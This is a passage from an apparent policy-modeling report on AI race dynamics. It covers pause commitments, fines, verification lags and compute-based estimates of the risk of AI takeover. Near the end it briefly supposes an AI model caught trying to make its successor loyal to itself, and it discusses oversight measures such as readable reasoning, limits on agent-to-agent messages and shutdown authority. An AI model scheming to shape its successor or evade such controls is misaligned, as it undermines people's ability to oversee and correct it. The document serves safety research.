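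Faster safety progress favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the same profit figures, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When the hazard grows with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh proved that the change in cutoffs outweighs this under their assumptions. A higher hazard also favors pacing. Greater patience can too, because the worst danger in a race comes late. But in their version with a linearly rising hazard, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

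When risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only outcome for firms that start level, even if they can reward and punish each other for any past action. Goodwill and reputation therefore can't make firms keep a promise under these conditions.

Under the leader's rule, a leader already above the safety threshold may find it best to race a little further before it pauses, so that it keeps its lead for longer. A company that speeds up just before honoring its commitment may be doing this. If safety is very far behind, the wait would be so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to race forever. A trigger set too late can therefore have a lower q than one set earlier, even though the danger is greater by then.

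Some of the assumptions favor restraint and others discourage it. Both firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, which no company knew in 2026. Each firm counts only its own lost profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. Safety also advances at a fixed rate, so a firm can't speed it up by moving researchers to it during a pause.

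### Progress that rivals can't see

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Real companies use their best AI models internally for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a new AI model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag.

Each firm then keeps pace with safety as long as everything it can see of its rival is consistent with pacing, and races forever once it sees otherwise. A firm that cheats races unopposed for the length of the lag and has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

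When the hazard above the threshold is constant, the comparison comes down to two short formulas. Write T for the lag, λ for the hazard and δ for the discount rate. Pacing forever is worth

1 / (δ − g(α − β))

and cheating is worth

(1 − exp(−kT)) / k + exp(−kT) / (k + β(1 − g)), where k = δ − α + βg + λ

In the second formula, the first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second term is the profit earned after the rival starts to race. Pacing continues if the first formula gives at least as much profit as the second.

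The table uses the earlier illustrative profit figures, a discount rate of 3, and invented hazards. One unit of time again represents a year.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.7, pacing is possible with a lag of two months but not three. A modeler who sees companies keeping their best models internal for longer should therefore lower q, even if nothing else has changed.

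Firms can gain from committing to reveal internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening or removing the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside organization such as METR that tracks a company's internal research and development.

### Where other race models differ

This literature usually starts from *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice to finish first. One of its best-known results is that knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh.

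The two results differ because of timing. A developer that chooses once can use news about a rival only to decide how much to compromise on safety. Firms that can keep adjusting can also use the news to punish a rival that cheats, and fear of punishment deters cheating. The results suggest, though neither proves, that an inspector should report whether a company is keeping its pause without revealing exactly how far its research has progressed.

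Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

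A simplified model shows how the harm from losing control, C, decides the outcome. A safe win is worth 1, losing to the rival 0 and a catastrophe −C. Two equal states have even odds if they make the same choice, and a state that races beats one that pauses 80 percent of the time. These odds are invented.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better when C is above 1.5. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only when C is above 7.5. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone barely lowers the risk. The rival will probably win anyway, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 15 percent.

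Below 1.5 both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 7.5 both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. In the world between these, Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, much like the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh. When the states are unequal, a fourth world, Subversion, can also occur, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

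A company has less reason than a state to hold back, because its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. For them a catastrophe is about as bad as losing the race, so C is close to zero. At a 15 percent risk, a company that looked only at its share price would race. Executives who also count their own lives, or everyone else's, have a higher C. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and expert statements as signs that governments' perceived C is rising, but concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited for now.

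The economist Li Gan has put numbers on a race between companies. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during the takeoff period. A catastrophe wipes out all of them, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Each lab weighs one more month of delay against a hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard that would make the month worth accepting:

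hurdle = N × δ + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, δ the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's values are 3, 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5, which make the hurdle about 8.3 percent a month. If the labs could agree on the same research share for all of them, the hurdle would be δ alone, or 0.25 percent. The formula multiplies δ by N because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

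| Gan's three-lab scenario | Share of compute on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one lab drops to the 0.06 percent share, its rivals drop only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

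The racing row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that labs race this hard, but it shows how much the prize would have to be worth if they do. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

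Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because every lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can hold without government involvement. The results differ mostly because Gan's labs each fix a research share for the whole takeoff period, so none can respond to a broken pledge, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how fast companies can see and respond to each other's moves, which is largely a question of verification.

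The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, does little about this. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race. Audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but labs in the model would then race faster and lose part of the safety gain. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may not shorten the time before rivals see each other's progress.

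### Stopping alone, or only if others stop

In late 2026, people who take the danger seriously began arguing publicly over the same question. The essayist Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*. SURA is short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a company worried about catastrophe should stop now and say why, whether or not anyone follows. Alexander adds in his definition that SURA's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

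Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause (Plan A), but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C, in which safety-minded companies stay in the race and handle the dangerous stage as well as they can. If those companies stop alone, he argues, Plan C is lost and careless companies win.

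Under Plan C, the careful companies would build powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safe, and "release [it] at the last possible moment" before rivals overtake them (Alexander, quoted in Vitalik Buterin's 2026 *Contra Scott on SURA*). As a step response, this is a delay as long as the lead. With a three-month lead, the delay is at most three months, however dangerous the model is.

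Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, agrees with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, he argues that only a company with a lead can afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The first table in this section is based on this argument, which is a good reason to expect a low q in a close race but doesn't settle whether rivals would respond to a pause.

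Buterin objects that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases one side decides it is the good one and speeds up. Mowshowitz grants that relying on Plan C is Alexander's strongest point, but expects that reasonable forms of unilateral stopping would help even Plan C.

The reply to Alexander that matters most to modelers came from Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops frontier training, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves staff to safety work and products. The company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

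A trial pause like this has a limited cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that it lasts two months, each month costs 3 percent of the company's value, and a joint pause would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.18. The company expects a net gain if the chance that rivals join is above 0.06 / 0.18, or one in three. A one-month trial would lower that threshold to one in six, but it would also give rivals less time to decide.

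Alexander treated a promise to pause *if others do* as the easier one to ask of a company. Irving disagrees, because keeping it requires acting on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do.

A short calculation, again with invented figures, supports Irving. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has really stopped, and then a source that is right 80 percent of the time reports that it has. The chance rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50 percent, so if the company stopped too, there would be an even chance that it was giving up its lead to a rival that had not stopped.

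Conditional promises can also fail without anyone breaking them. If two companies each promise to pause once the other does, both can keep racing. In the notation for competitor clauses, q could be 0.9 while a, the chance that the condition holds, is close to zero. Anthropic's clause has this problem because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. A modeler should code Irving's trial pause differently, with a equal to 1, a short response, and some chance that it leads to a longer joint pause.

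An older GovAI proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, avoids part of the difficulty. All frontier developers would pause certain work whenever any one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume only after those capabilities had been dealt with. Companies can check this condition more easily because it depends on a test result instead of a guess about a rival's intentions, but they still have to trust each other to report the result.

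According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander later wrote that if governments won't agree on a pause, his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to work one out among themselves. That position is closer to Irving's than the original argument suggested. They now differ mainly on who should move first, and on how much evidence.

The same dispute exists between countries. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate hard with China, and resume only if talks fail, and then as slowly as it safely can. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

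### What a fine would have to cost

A government can raise q by making a broken promise expensive. The expected fine has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise:

chance of being caught × fine ≥ value of the head start

In Gan's model, saving a month is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's value, with 0.25 percent coming from discounting and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize. For a hypothetical lab worth $1 trillion, that is $27.5 billion a month.

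California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to count 27,500 separate violations to cancel the value of one month's lead. The European maximum is 3 percent of turnover. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which equals the value of less than two days' lead. Under Gan's milder scenario, a month is worth about 0.57 percent of the company, or $5.7 billion, and the European fine equals the value of about eight days' lead. The value of a month is very uncertain, but California's maximum fine for one violation would be too small even if Gan's estimates were a hundred times too high.

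Outside verification changes this calculation more than a larger fine does, because it raises the chance of being caught and shortens the head start. Suppose a company can cheat on a six-month pause for the full six months, with an even chance that anyone ever finds out. The head start is worth $165 billion, and the fine would have to be $330 billion, a third of the company. If evaluators inside the company would find out within a month nine times in ten, the fine would need to be only about $31 billion. (The chances of being caught are invented.)

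No legislature is close to imposing fines of that size either, but other consequences can add to the penalty for a breach. Rivals that learn of a breach can start racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh, and a regulator with the power to stop a training run could take away the head start. A government that raises fines only for evasion may lead developers to revise their commitments more often instead, since revisions would still carry no penalty.

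### A rule for q

These pieces fit into the formula from the start of the section, with one new term and a new definition of M:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B + F − u × M) / 0.05))

F is the expected fine as a share of the company's value. M is still the months of position at stake, but verification now limits it. If companies have linked their promises, a company that pauses can resume once it discovers that a rival hasn't stopped, so it loses ground only until then. M is therefore the shorter of the promised pause and the detection delay, minus the company's lead, with a minimum of zero. If nobody can check or nobody would respond, the detection delay is as long as the pause.

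Here are two contrasting settings for a company worth $1 trillion. They use a u of 3 percent, close to Gan's 2.75 percent, and the other figures are invented.

| | Close race, no checks | Moderate lead, outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Promised pause | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lead | 1 month | 4 months |
| Detection delay | 6 months | 2 months |
| Hazard cut that leaders expect (B) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
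| Expected fine (F) | About 0 | 0.00135 (90% chance of $1.5 billion) |
| Months at stake (M) | 5 | 0 |
| q | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The following results come from changing one line of the first setting at a time. Shortening the detection delay to two months raises q the most, from 0.07 to 0.45. A four-month lead raises it to 0.31, and a higher perceived hazard raises it to 0.14. The larger fine leaves q at about 0.07.

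The rule assumes that a company loses nothing as long as it stays ahead. In Gan's contest, every lost month lowers a company's odds, even if it is still in front. Following Gan means leaving out the lead and setting M to 6 and 2 months, which changes the two values of q to 0.04 and 0.51. The ranking stays the same, but a company with a comfortable lead looks much less reliable.

The formula gives the chance that a company is willing to keep its promise. A willing company can still fail by accident, for example because a test misses the trigger, so a modeler should multiply the result by the chance that no such accident happens. The modeler should also take competition out of the revision rate and the competitor clause to avoid counting the same pressure twice.

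The three coded cases offer a rough check. OpenAI's response to Astra lasted less than a month. If the company had at least a month's lead, M is zero, and with B at 0.02 the formula gives 0.60. Anthropic's promise to pause might have meant stopping for years. For a two-year pause with a two-month lead, M is 22 and q is far below 1 percent, even with B as high as 0.18. The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 required little delay, so their q is also about 0.60. Anthropic honored its Opus 4 commitment, OpenAI partly honored its own, and Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, which is the order the rule would predict. But anyone can make a rule fit three cases after the fact, so the rule won't face a real test until the next trigger.

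## Estimating how much risk a kept commitment removes

A company's willingness to keep a promise affects the catastrophe estimate only in proportion to D, the risk that a kept promise removes. The earlier examples calculated D from invented hazards. Li Gan's papers from October and November 2026 instead derive the hazard from how a developer uses its computing power during takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

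### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

All four papers use the same model, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) explains most fully. A developer's stock of computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does. The developer uses a share x of it for capability research, a share s for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

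Capability, C, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

dC/dt = φ(C) × √(x × K)

The square root reflects diminishing returns to research, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(C) accounts for AI models helping with AI research. It rises tenfold over the period, which makes progress slow at first and then very fast. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and 3 more to reach the end.

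Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

Here σ is the knowledge gained in a month at the usual 5 percent share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from watching the models it has already released. The hazard is then

λ = [h(C) + k(C) × dC/dt] × exp(−S)

The first term, h(C), is the state hazard, which comes from having a model of capability C in use and adds up month by month. The second is the advance hazard, which comes from training a stronger model that nobody yet understands and depends on how much capability the developer gains. Knowledge scales both down. Gan's σ is 0.086, so a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazards by 8.3 percent, and a year reduces them by about 64 percent.

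Slower development therefore lowers risk because the developer knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but raises risk because the developer spends longer at that level, exposed to the state hazard.

### Whose numbers these are

The main inputs come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August post from the AI Futures Project. They supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, they put the chance at around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China. They offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard it is to make AI safe.

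A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state hazard and half is advance hazard. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end.

To turn the 40 percent into a value for σ, Gan chose to represent the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share and compute held constant. The pause multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, cutting it from 1.386 to 0.493. State hazard during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

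So the model assumes the 35-point drop and can't be evidence for it. A pause at the start is also a loose match for the safety-case regime, which Lifland and colleagues like partly because it would slow companies late in the takeoff. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. With the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, the same pause would leave a 57 percent chance of catastrophe if σ were half as large and a 17 percent chance if σ were twice as large.

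Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites forecasters at Samotsvety, who put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. For the 25 percent case, Gan cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion, which gives 10 percent. The last two rows of the table apply the same scaling to lower estimates.

| Catastrophe risk at full speed | After the 12-month pause | Risk removed (D) |
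|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The pause removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard in every row. D and P_race have to come from the same scenario, because combining D from the top row with P_race from the bottom row gives a negative probability.

Catastrophe in this model means losing control of a misaligned AI. Most of the triggers in current safety frameworks concern weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger depends on who can use an AI system and what they ask it to do. Gan's numbers fit the triggers for automated AI research much better. A modeler who wants to cover misuse should add a separate hazard for it.

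### What a pause does, and why its date matters

When a developer stops capability research, dC/dt falls to zero and the advance hazard disappears. The state hazard remains because the strongest existing model keeps its capability, and this hazard declines only as fast as safety knowledge grows. When research restarts, both hazards are lower than they would have been without the pause, because the developer knows more about safety.

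Whether the pause helps overall has a neat answer if compute stands still. A pause of L months adds a state hazard of

(current state hazard / σ) × (1 − exp(−σL))

and removes

(hazard still to come) × (1 − exp(−σL))

The bracket containing L is the same in both, so the length of the pause cancels out of the comparison. The pause lowers total risk if σ times the hazard still to come is larger than the current state hazard.

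At the start of the takeoff period, pausing wins easily, because the first model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is ahead. Near the end it loses. With Gan's inputs, a 12-month pause has these results, depending on when it begins:

| Start of the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Month 0 | 40% |
| Month 12 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 67% |
| Month 16 | 77% |
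| Month 17 | 90% |

In the last two rows, a company stops training but spends a year using a model that is almost as capable as the best human experts and that it barely understands how to control. Also taking the model out of use would avoid much of that hazard. For a commitment with a late trigger, a modeler therefore has to know whether "pause" covers the company's own use of its existing model.

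Lifland and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and want the slowdown late, when going too fast is most dangerous and the company has smarter AI to help with safety research. The disagreement is mostly about σ, which Gan's baseline holds constant. At month 17, a pause would lower risk only if safety research were then more than three times as productive as Gan assumes. Near-expert AI might make it that productive, but safety research done by a model that may be misaligned might be hard to trust.

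### Pausing while the chips pile up

Data centers keep growing during a pause. After 12 months, the developer has four times the compute, and its research runs twice as fast as it would have without the wait. If it goes back to spending half of its compute on capability research, it finishes the takeoff period around month 23 instead of month 30. The 12-month pause delays the end by only about five months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 52 percent instead of 40 percent.

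The developer can avoid this by restarting with a smaller share of its compute. Since compute has quadrupled, an eighth of it now provides as much as half did before, and the old schedule resumes exactly a year late. But developers who promise to pause rarely specify how fast they may go afterward.

The developer's use of its idle chips matters even more. If it moves them all to safety research for the year, the safety share rises from 5 to 55 percent. Because of diminishing returns, learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast, but that is enough to lower the developer's own risk to about 20 percent, even if it then restarts at full speed. A promise only to "pause" could lead to either of these outcomes, which are 32 percentage points apart.

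### A rival that keeps going

So far the developer has had the frontier to itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country, six months behind, which doesn't stop when the leader does. Its capability, C_B, grows in two ways:

dC_B/dt = own research + 0.106 × (C − C_B)

The second part is diffusion, which is what the follower learns by copying the leader. It closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy and the follower has to rely on its own slow research, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

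The 12-month figure is again a judgment by Lifland and colleagues, who estimated that China trails the United States by four to eight months and would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan chose the diffusion rate to match. These estimates imply that copying accounts for 58 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is eight months and 94 percent if it is four.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead is better measured in compute than in months, because the US has about nine times as much AI compute. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is as slow as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A follower with a ninth of the compute would do research a third as fast as the leader, and Gan's results for followers on either side of that speed put the catch-up time between 7.6 and 9.1 months. Parrack's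 ratio therefore shortens the time a leader can pause before the follower catches up, but it also makes the lead easier to win back, which is closer to Parrack's point. In one of Gan's cases, the follower overtakes during a 36-month wait, but the leader restarts and still finishes first.

The figures below are for global risk, counting catastrophes that start in either country, and assume that the danger ends once one country completes its takeoff. During the pauses, safety research continues and also uses the chips from capability research. The last column shows results with the model refitted to a slower takeoff.

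| Scenario | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

A mutual pause of 12 months leaves 27 percent risk, only slightly less than the 29 percent left when the leader pauses alone. Ten points of that 29 percent come from the follower's less careful program. Agreement helps because it lets the pause last longer, whereas a leader that pauses alone has to restart by month 12 or lose its lead.

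These results depend heavily on the assumption about when the danger ends. Gan suggests that the first country to finish might use its AI to defend everyone against the other country's. If it doesn't, and the follower completes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 percent for the race, 94 percent for the leader's solitary pause and 79 percent for the 24-month mutual pause. The leader's pause removes 51 points of risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but only 5 if it lasts until the follower does too. No other choice in the model changes D as much, and there's very little evidence about which assumption is right.

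Some kinds of restraint increase overall risk when a rival is racing. A monthly cap on the leader's hazard lowers its own program's risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the world's risk from 80 to 97 percent. The cap constrains the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower catches up while both countries have extremely capable and poorly understood models. D can therefore be negative, which a modeler will miss by assuming that a kept commitment always helps.

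### How long a mutual pause can last

A mutual pause freezes both countries' capabilities but lets their data centers keep growing, so the agreement weakens over time. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader. If it waits a year, it has four times the compute and needs 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The capability gap looks the same throughout those two years, but the time available to discover a violation and respond to it halves.

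Gan calculates when a shrinking catch-up time breaks an agreement by asking how much each country would pay for inspections. In the example, compared with racing, cooperating is worth 1.5 more to each country and undetected cheating is worth 2.2 more. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32 percent chance (1 − 1.5/2.2) of finding a violation in time. As the catch-up time shortens, inspections must become more intensive to keep that chance, but no country will pay more for them than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's inspection costs, the required inspections reach that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9. Gan invented these payoffs, and no evidence supports the particular values.

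The 24-month and 36-month pauses in the table both run past that date, so their low risks assume agreements that, at the baseline cost, at least one country would no longer want to keep. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research lowers the risk after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent and makes cooperation valuable enough to last until month 25.5.

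Similar rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost the two would never reach an agreement. Companies are often closer to each other than the two countries in Gan's example, and they copy each other. A modeler shouldn't apply the 36-month result to a pause among companies without estimating how long such a pause could last. A simulation can draw the length of the pause at random and then use the risk for that length, including the risk from any race that follows.

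### Nominal and effective delay

A pause in AI development can delay the arrival of dangerous AI by much less time than the pause itself lasts. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining in November 2026 delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the team thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

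The postponement had so little effect because it stopped only the training run. Researchers at Anthropic could still test ideas, improve algorithms and use existing models to help them. When the run starts, it will use whatever they have found in the meantime. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the improvements that accumulate during such a delay an algorithmic overhang.

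That proposal would let training continue but restrict use of the new model. A developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version early to deal with a specific incident.

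Waiting periods like this slow the feedback loop that makes a takeoff fast, in which each model helps build the next, and they apply again with every new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and its chief executive has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The table below gives Lifland's medians for both, next to the six-week delay. The last column converts them into risk, starting from 75 percent and using Gan's estimate that a month of delay at full speed removes about 0.083 of cumulative hazard.

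| Response | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that surpasses top experts | Rough risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Same | 74.8% |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 73% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 62 to 67% |

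The risk column gives only rough magnitudes. A month gained by slowing research is not quite the same as a month gained by a waiting period, and later months of delay are worth less than the first. Lifland also calls the assumption behind the last row generous, since it applies the waiting period to every small improvement in a model.

A 14-day wait can cause a four-week delay because models improve so quickly near the end of the takeoff period that a two-week-old model is a much worse research assistant than a new one. Every step therefore takes longer, and the next model also arrives later. If all work stopped during each wait, the delay over ten generations of models would be 140 days. The actual delay is much shorter because research continues with the older models.

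When research uses the AI model from a few weeks earlier, Gan's equations put the delay at the end of the takeoff at about 1.8 times the wait, close to Lifland's ratio. This agreement is only limited reassurance, since Gan built the equations around the AI Futures Project's milestones. The ratio falls for long waits. In Gan's simulations, a 21-month lag delays no milestone by more than 12 months, because growing compute makes up for the weaker AI model.

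Cutting the research budget also produces an effective delay. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute spent on capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 22 months, and cutting the share to 15 percent lengthens the period to about 25 months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their estimate is longer than Gan's partly because their cap could begin before the takeoff does. They think even a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

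When a company announces a six-week delay, a modeler should therefore ask which activity stops, whether the rest of the research continues, and whether the delay happens once or with every model. The r in the step response should be the effective delay. Using six weeks for Anthropic's postponement would overstate r by a factor of about 17.

### Safeguards that don't slow anything

Many company commitments involve no delay. Safeguards lower the hazard directly without changing dC/dt, and different safeguards affect different terms in Gan's equations. Better monitoring of a deployed model reduces h(C). Safer training methods also reduce k(C), because they make the next model less likely to have unexpected properties. More safety research raises S.

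*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much extra safety research reduces risk when the compute for it is taken from customers. The developer moves compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the beginning, and keeps capability research on schedule. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. That is about 70 percent of the reduction from the 12-month pause with no growth in compute, and it requires no delay. Also letting the developer slow capability research improves the result by less than a percentage point.

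This estimate suggests that safeguards remove a lot of risk relative to what a company gives up for them, which may be true for a company with a rival close behind. But it depends on the same untested σ as the other estimates. It also assumes that the company actually moves the compute and correctly labels its work as safety research.

A late trigger reduces the benefit of safeguards less than the benefit of a pause. Suppose a hypothetical set of controls halves the state hazard. Controls in place throughout the takeoff period cut the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent. If they start only in month 15, the risk is 68 percent, because most of the hazard is still ahead. A 12-month pause starting in month 15 has about the same effect, leaving the risk at 67 percent. Doing both lowers it to 56 percent. Because the controls make the pause itself safer, a company that plans to pause late should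 have them ready first.

Lifland and colleagues want regulators to reward this kind of response. They write that if a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, slowing down probably helps, but the company should above all take that model out of use. They also suggest using models whose reasoning people can read, despite the extra cost, limiting what internal AI agents can pass to one another, and giving a named person the authority to shut a model down. Each of these measures needs its own estimate of how much hazard it removes, and there is little published evidence for any such estimate.

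### Preparation before the trigger

Companies that expect to face a trigger start work before capability reaches C*, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with safety gains of this kind. A pure step leaves out these gains because it gives a promise no value until C*, and none at all if the company then breaks it.

Work of this kind reduces risk before the trigger, but its larger effect comes afterward, in the case where the company drops its promise and still has the safeguards. The two-outcome formula needs a third quantity, P_prep, the probability of catastrophe if the company prepares for the response and then doesn't make it in full:

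P = q × P_kept + (1 − q) × P_prep

In the invented two-year example, suppose preparation lowers the hazard from 0.2 to 0.15 percent a month for the last three months before the trigger. Suppose also that, if the company breaks its promise, the half-finished safeguards keep the second-year hazard at 1.25 percent a month instead of 2 percent. P_prep is then about 16 percent, compared with 23 percent for P_race, and P_kept stays at about 8 percent.

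With q at 0.40, the mean from the three coded cases, the estimate falls from 17 percent to 13 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second year, and the early months of preparation account for about 0.1 percentage points. Raising q also lowers the estimate by less than before, because a kept commitment now removes only 8 percentage points more risk than a broken one. Good preparation therefore makes a commitment reduce risk more, but makes it less important whether the company keeps it.

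Preparation counts as an effect of the promise only if the company wouldn't have done it anyway. Developers also build safeguards because customers want them, the law requires them or an accident has alarmed people, and the effect of those safeguards belongs in P_race. Comparing similar safeguards that a company did and didn't promise would help separate the two effects, but companies publish too little for anyone to do this well.

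The size of the effect also depends on whether staff expect the promise to bind. Managers who expect the company to rewrite its policy before the trigger have little reason to spend money on preparation, so a modeler who assumes a high revision rate should also assume less preparation. A model should also give no credit for work on safeguards that the company had no chance of finishing. For a promise such as Anthropic's ASL-3, whose safeguards the company could build at reasonable cost, preparation may be most of what the promise contributed.

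## Computing the catastrophe estimate and testing it

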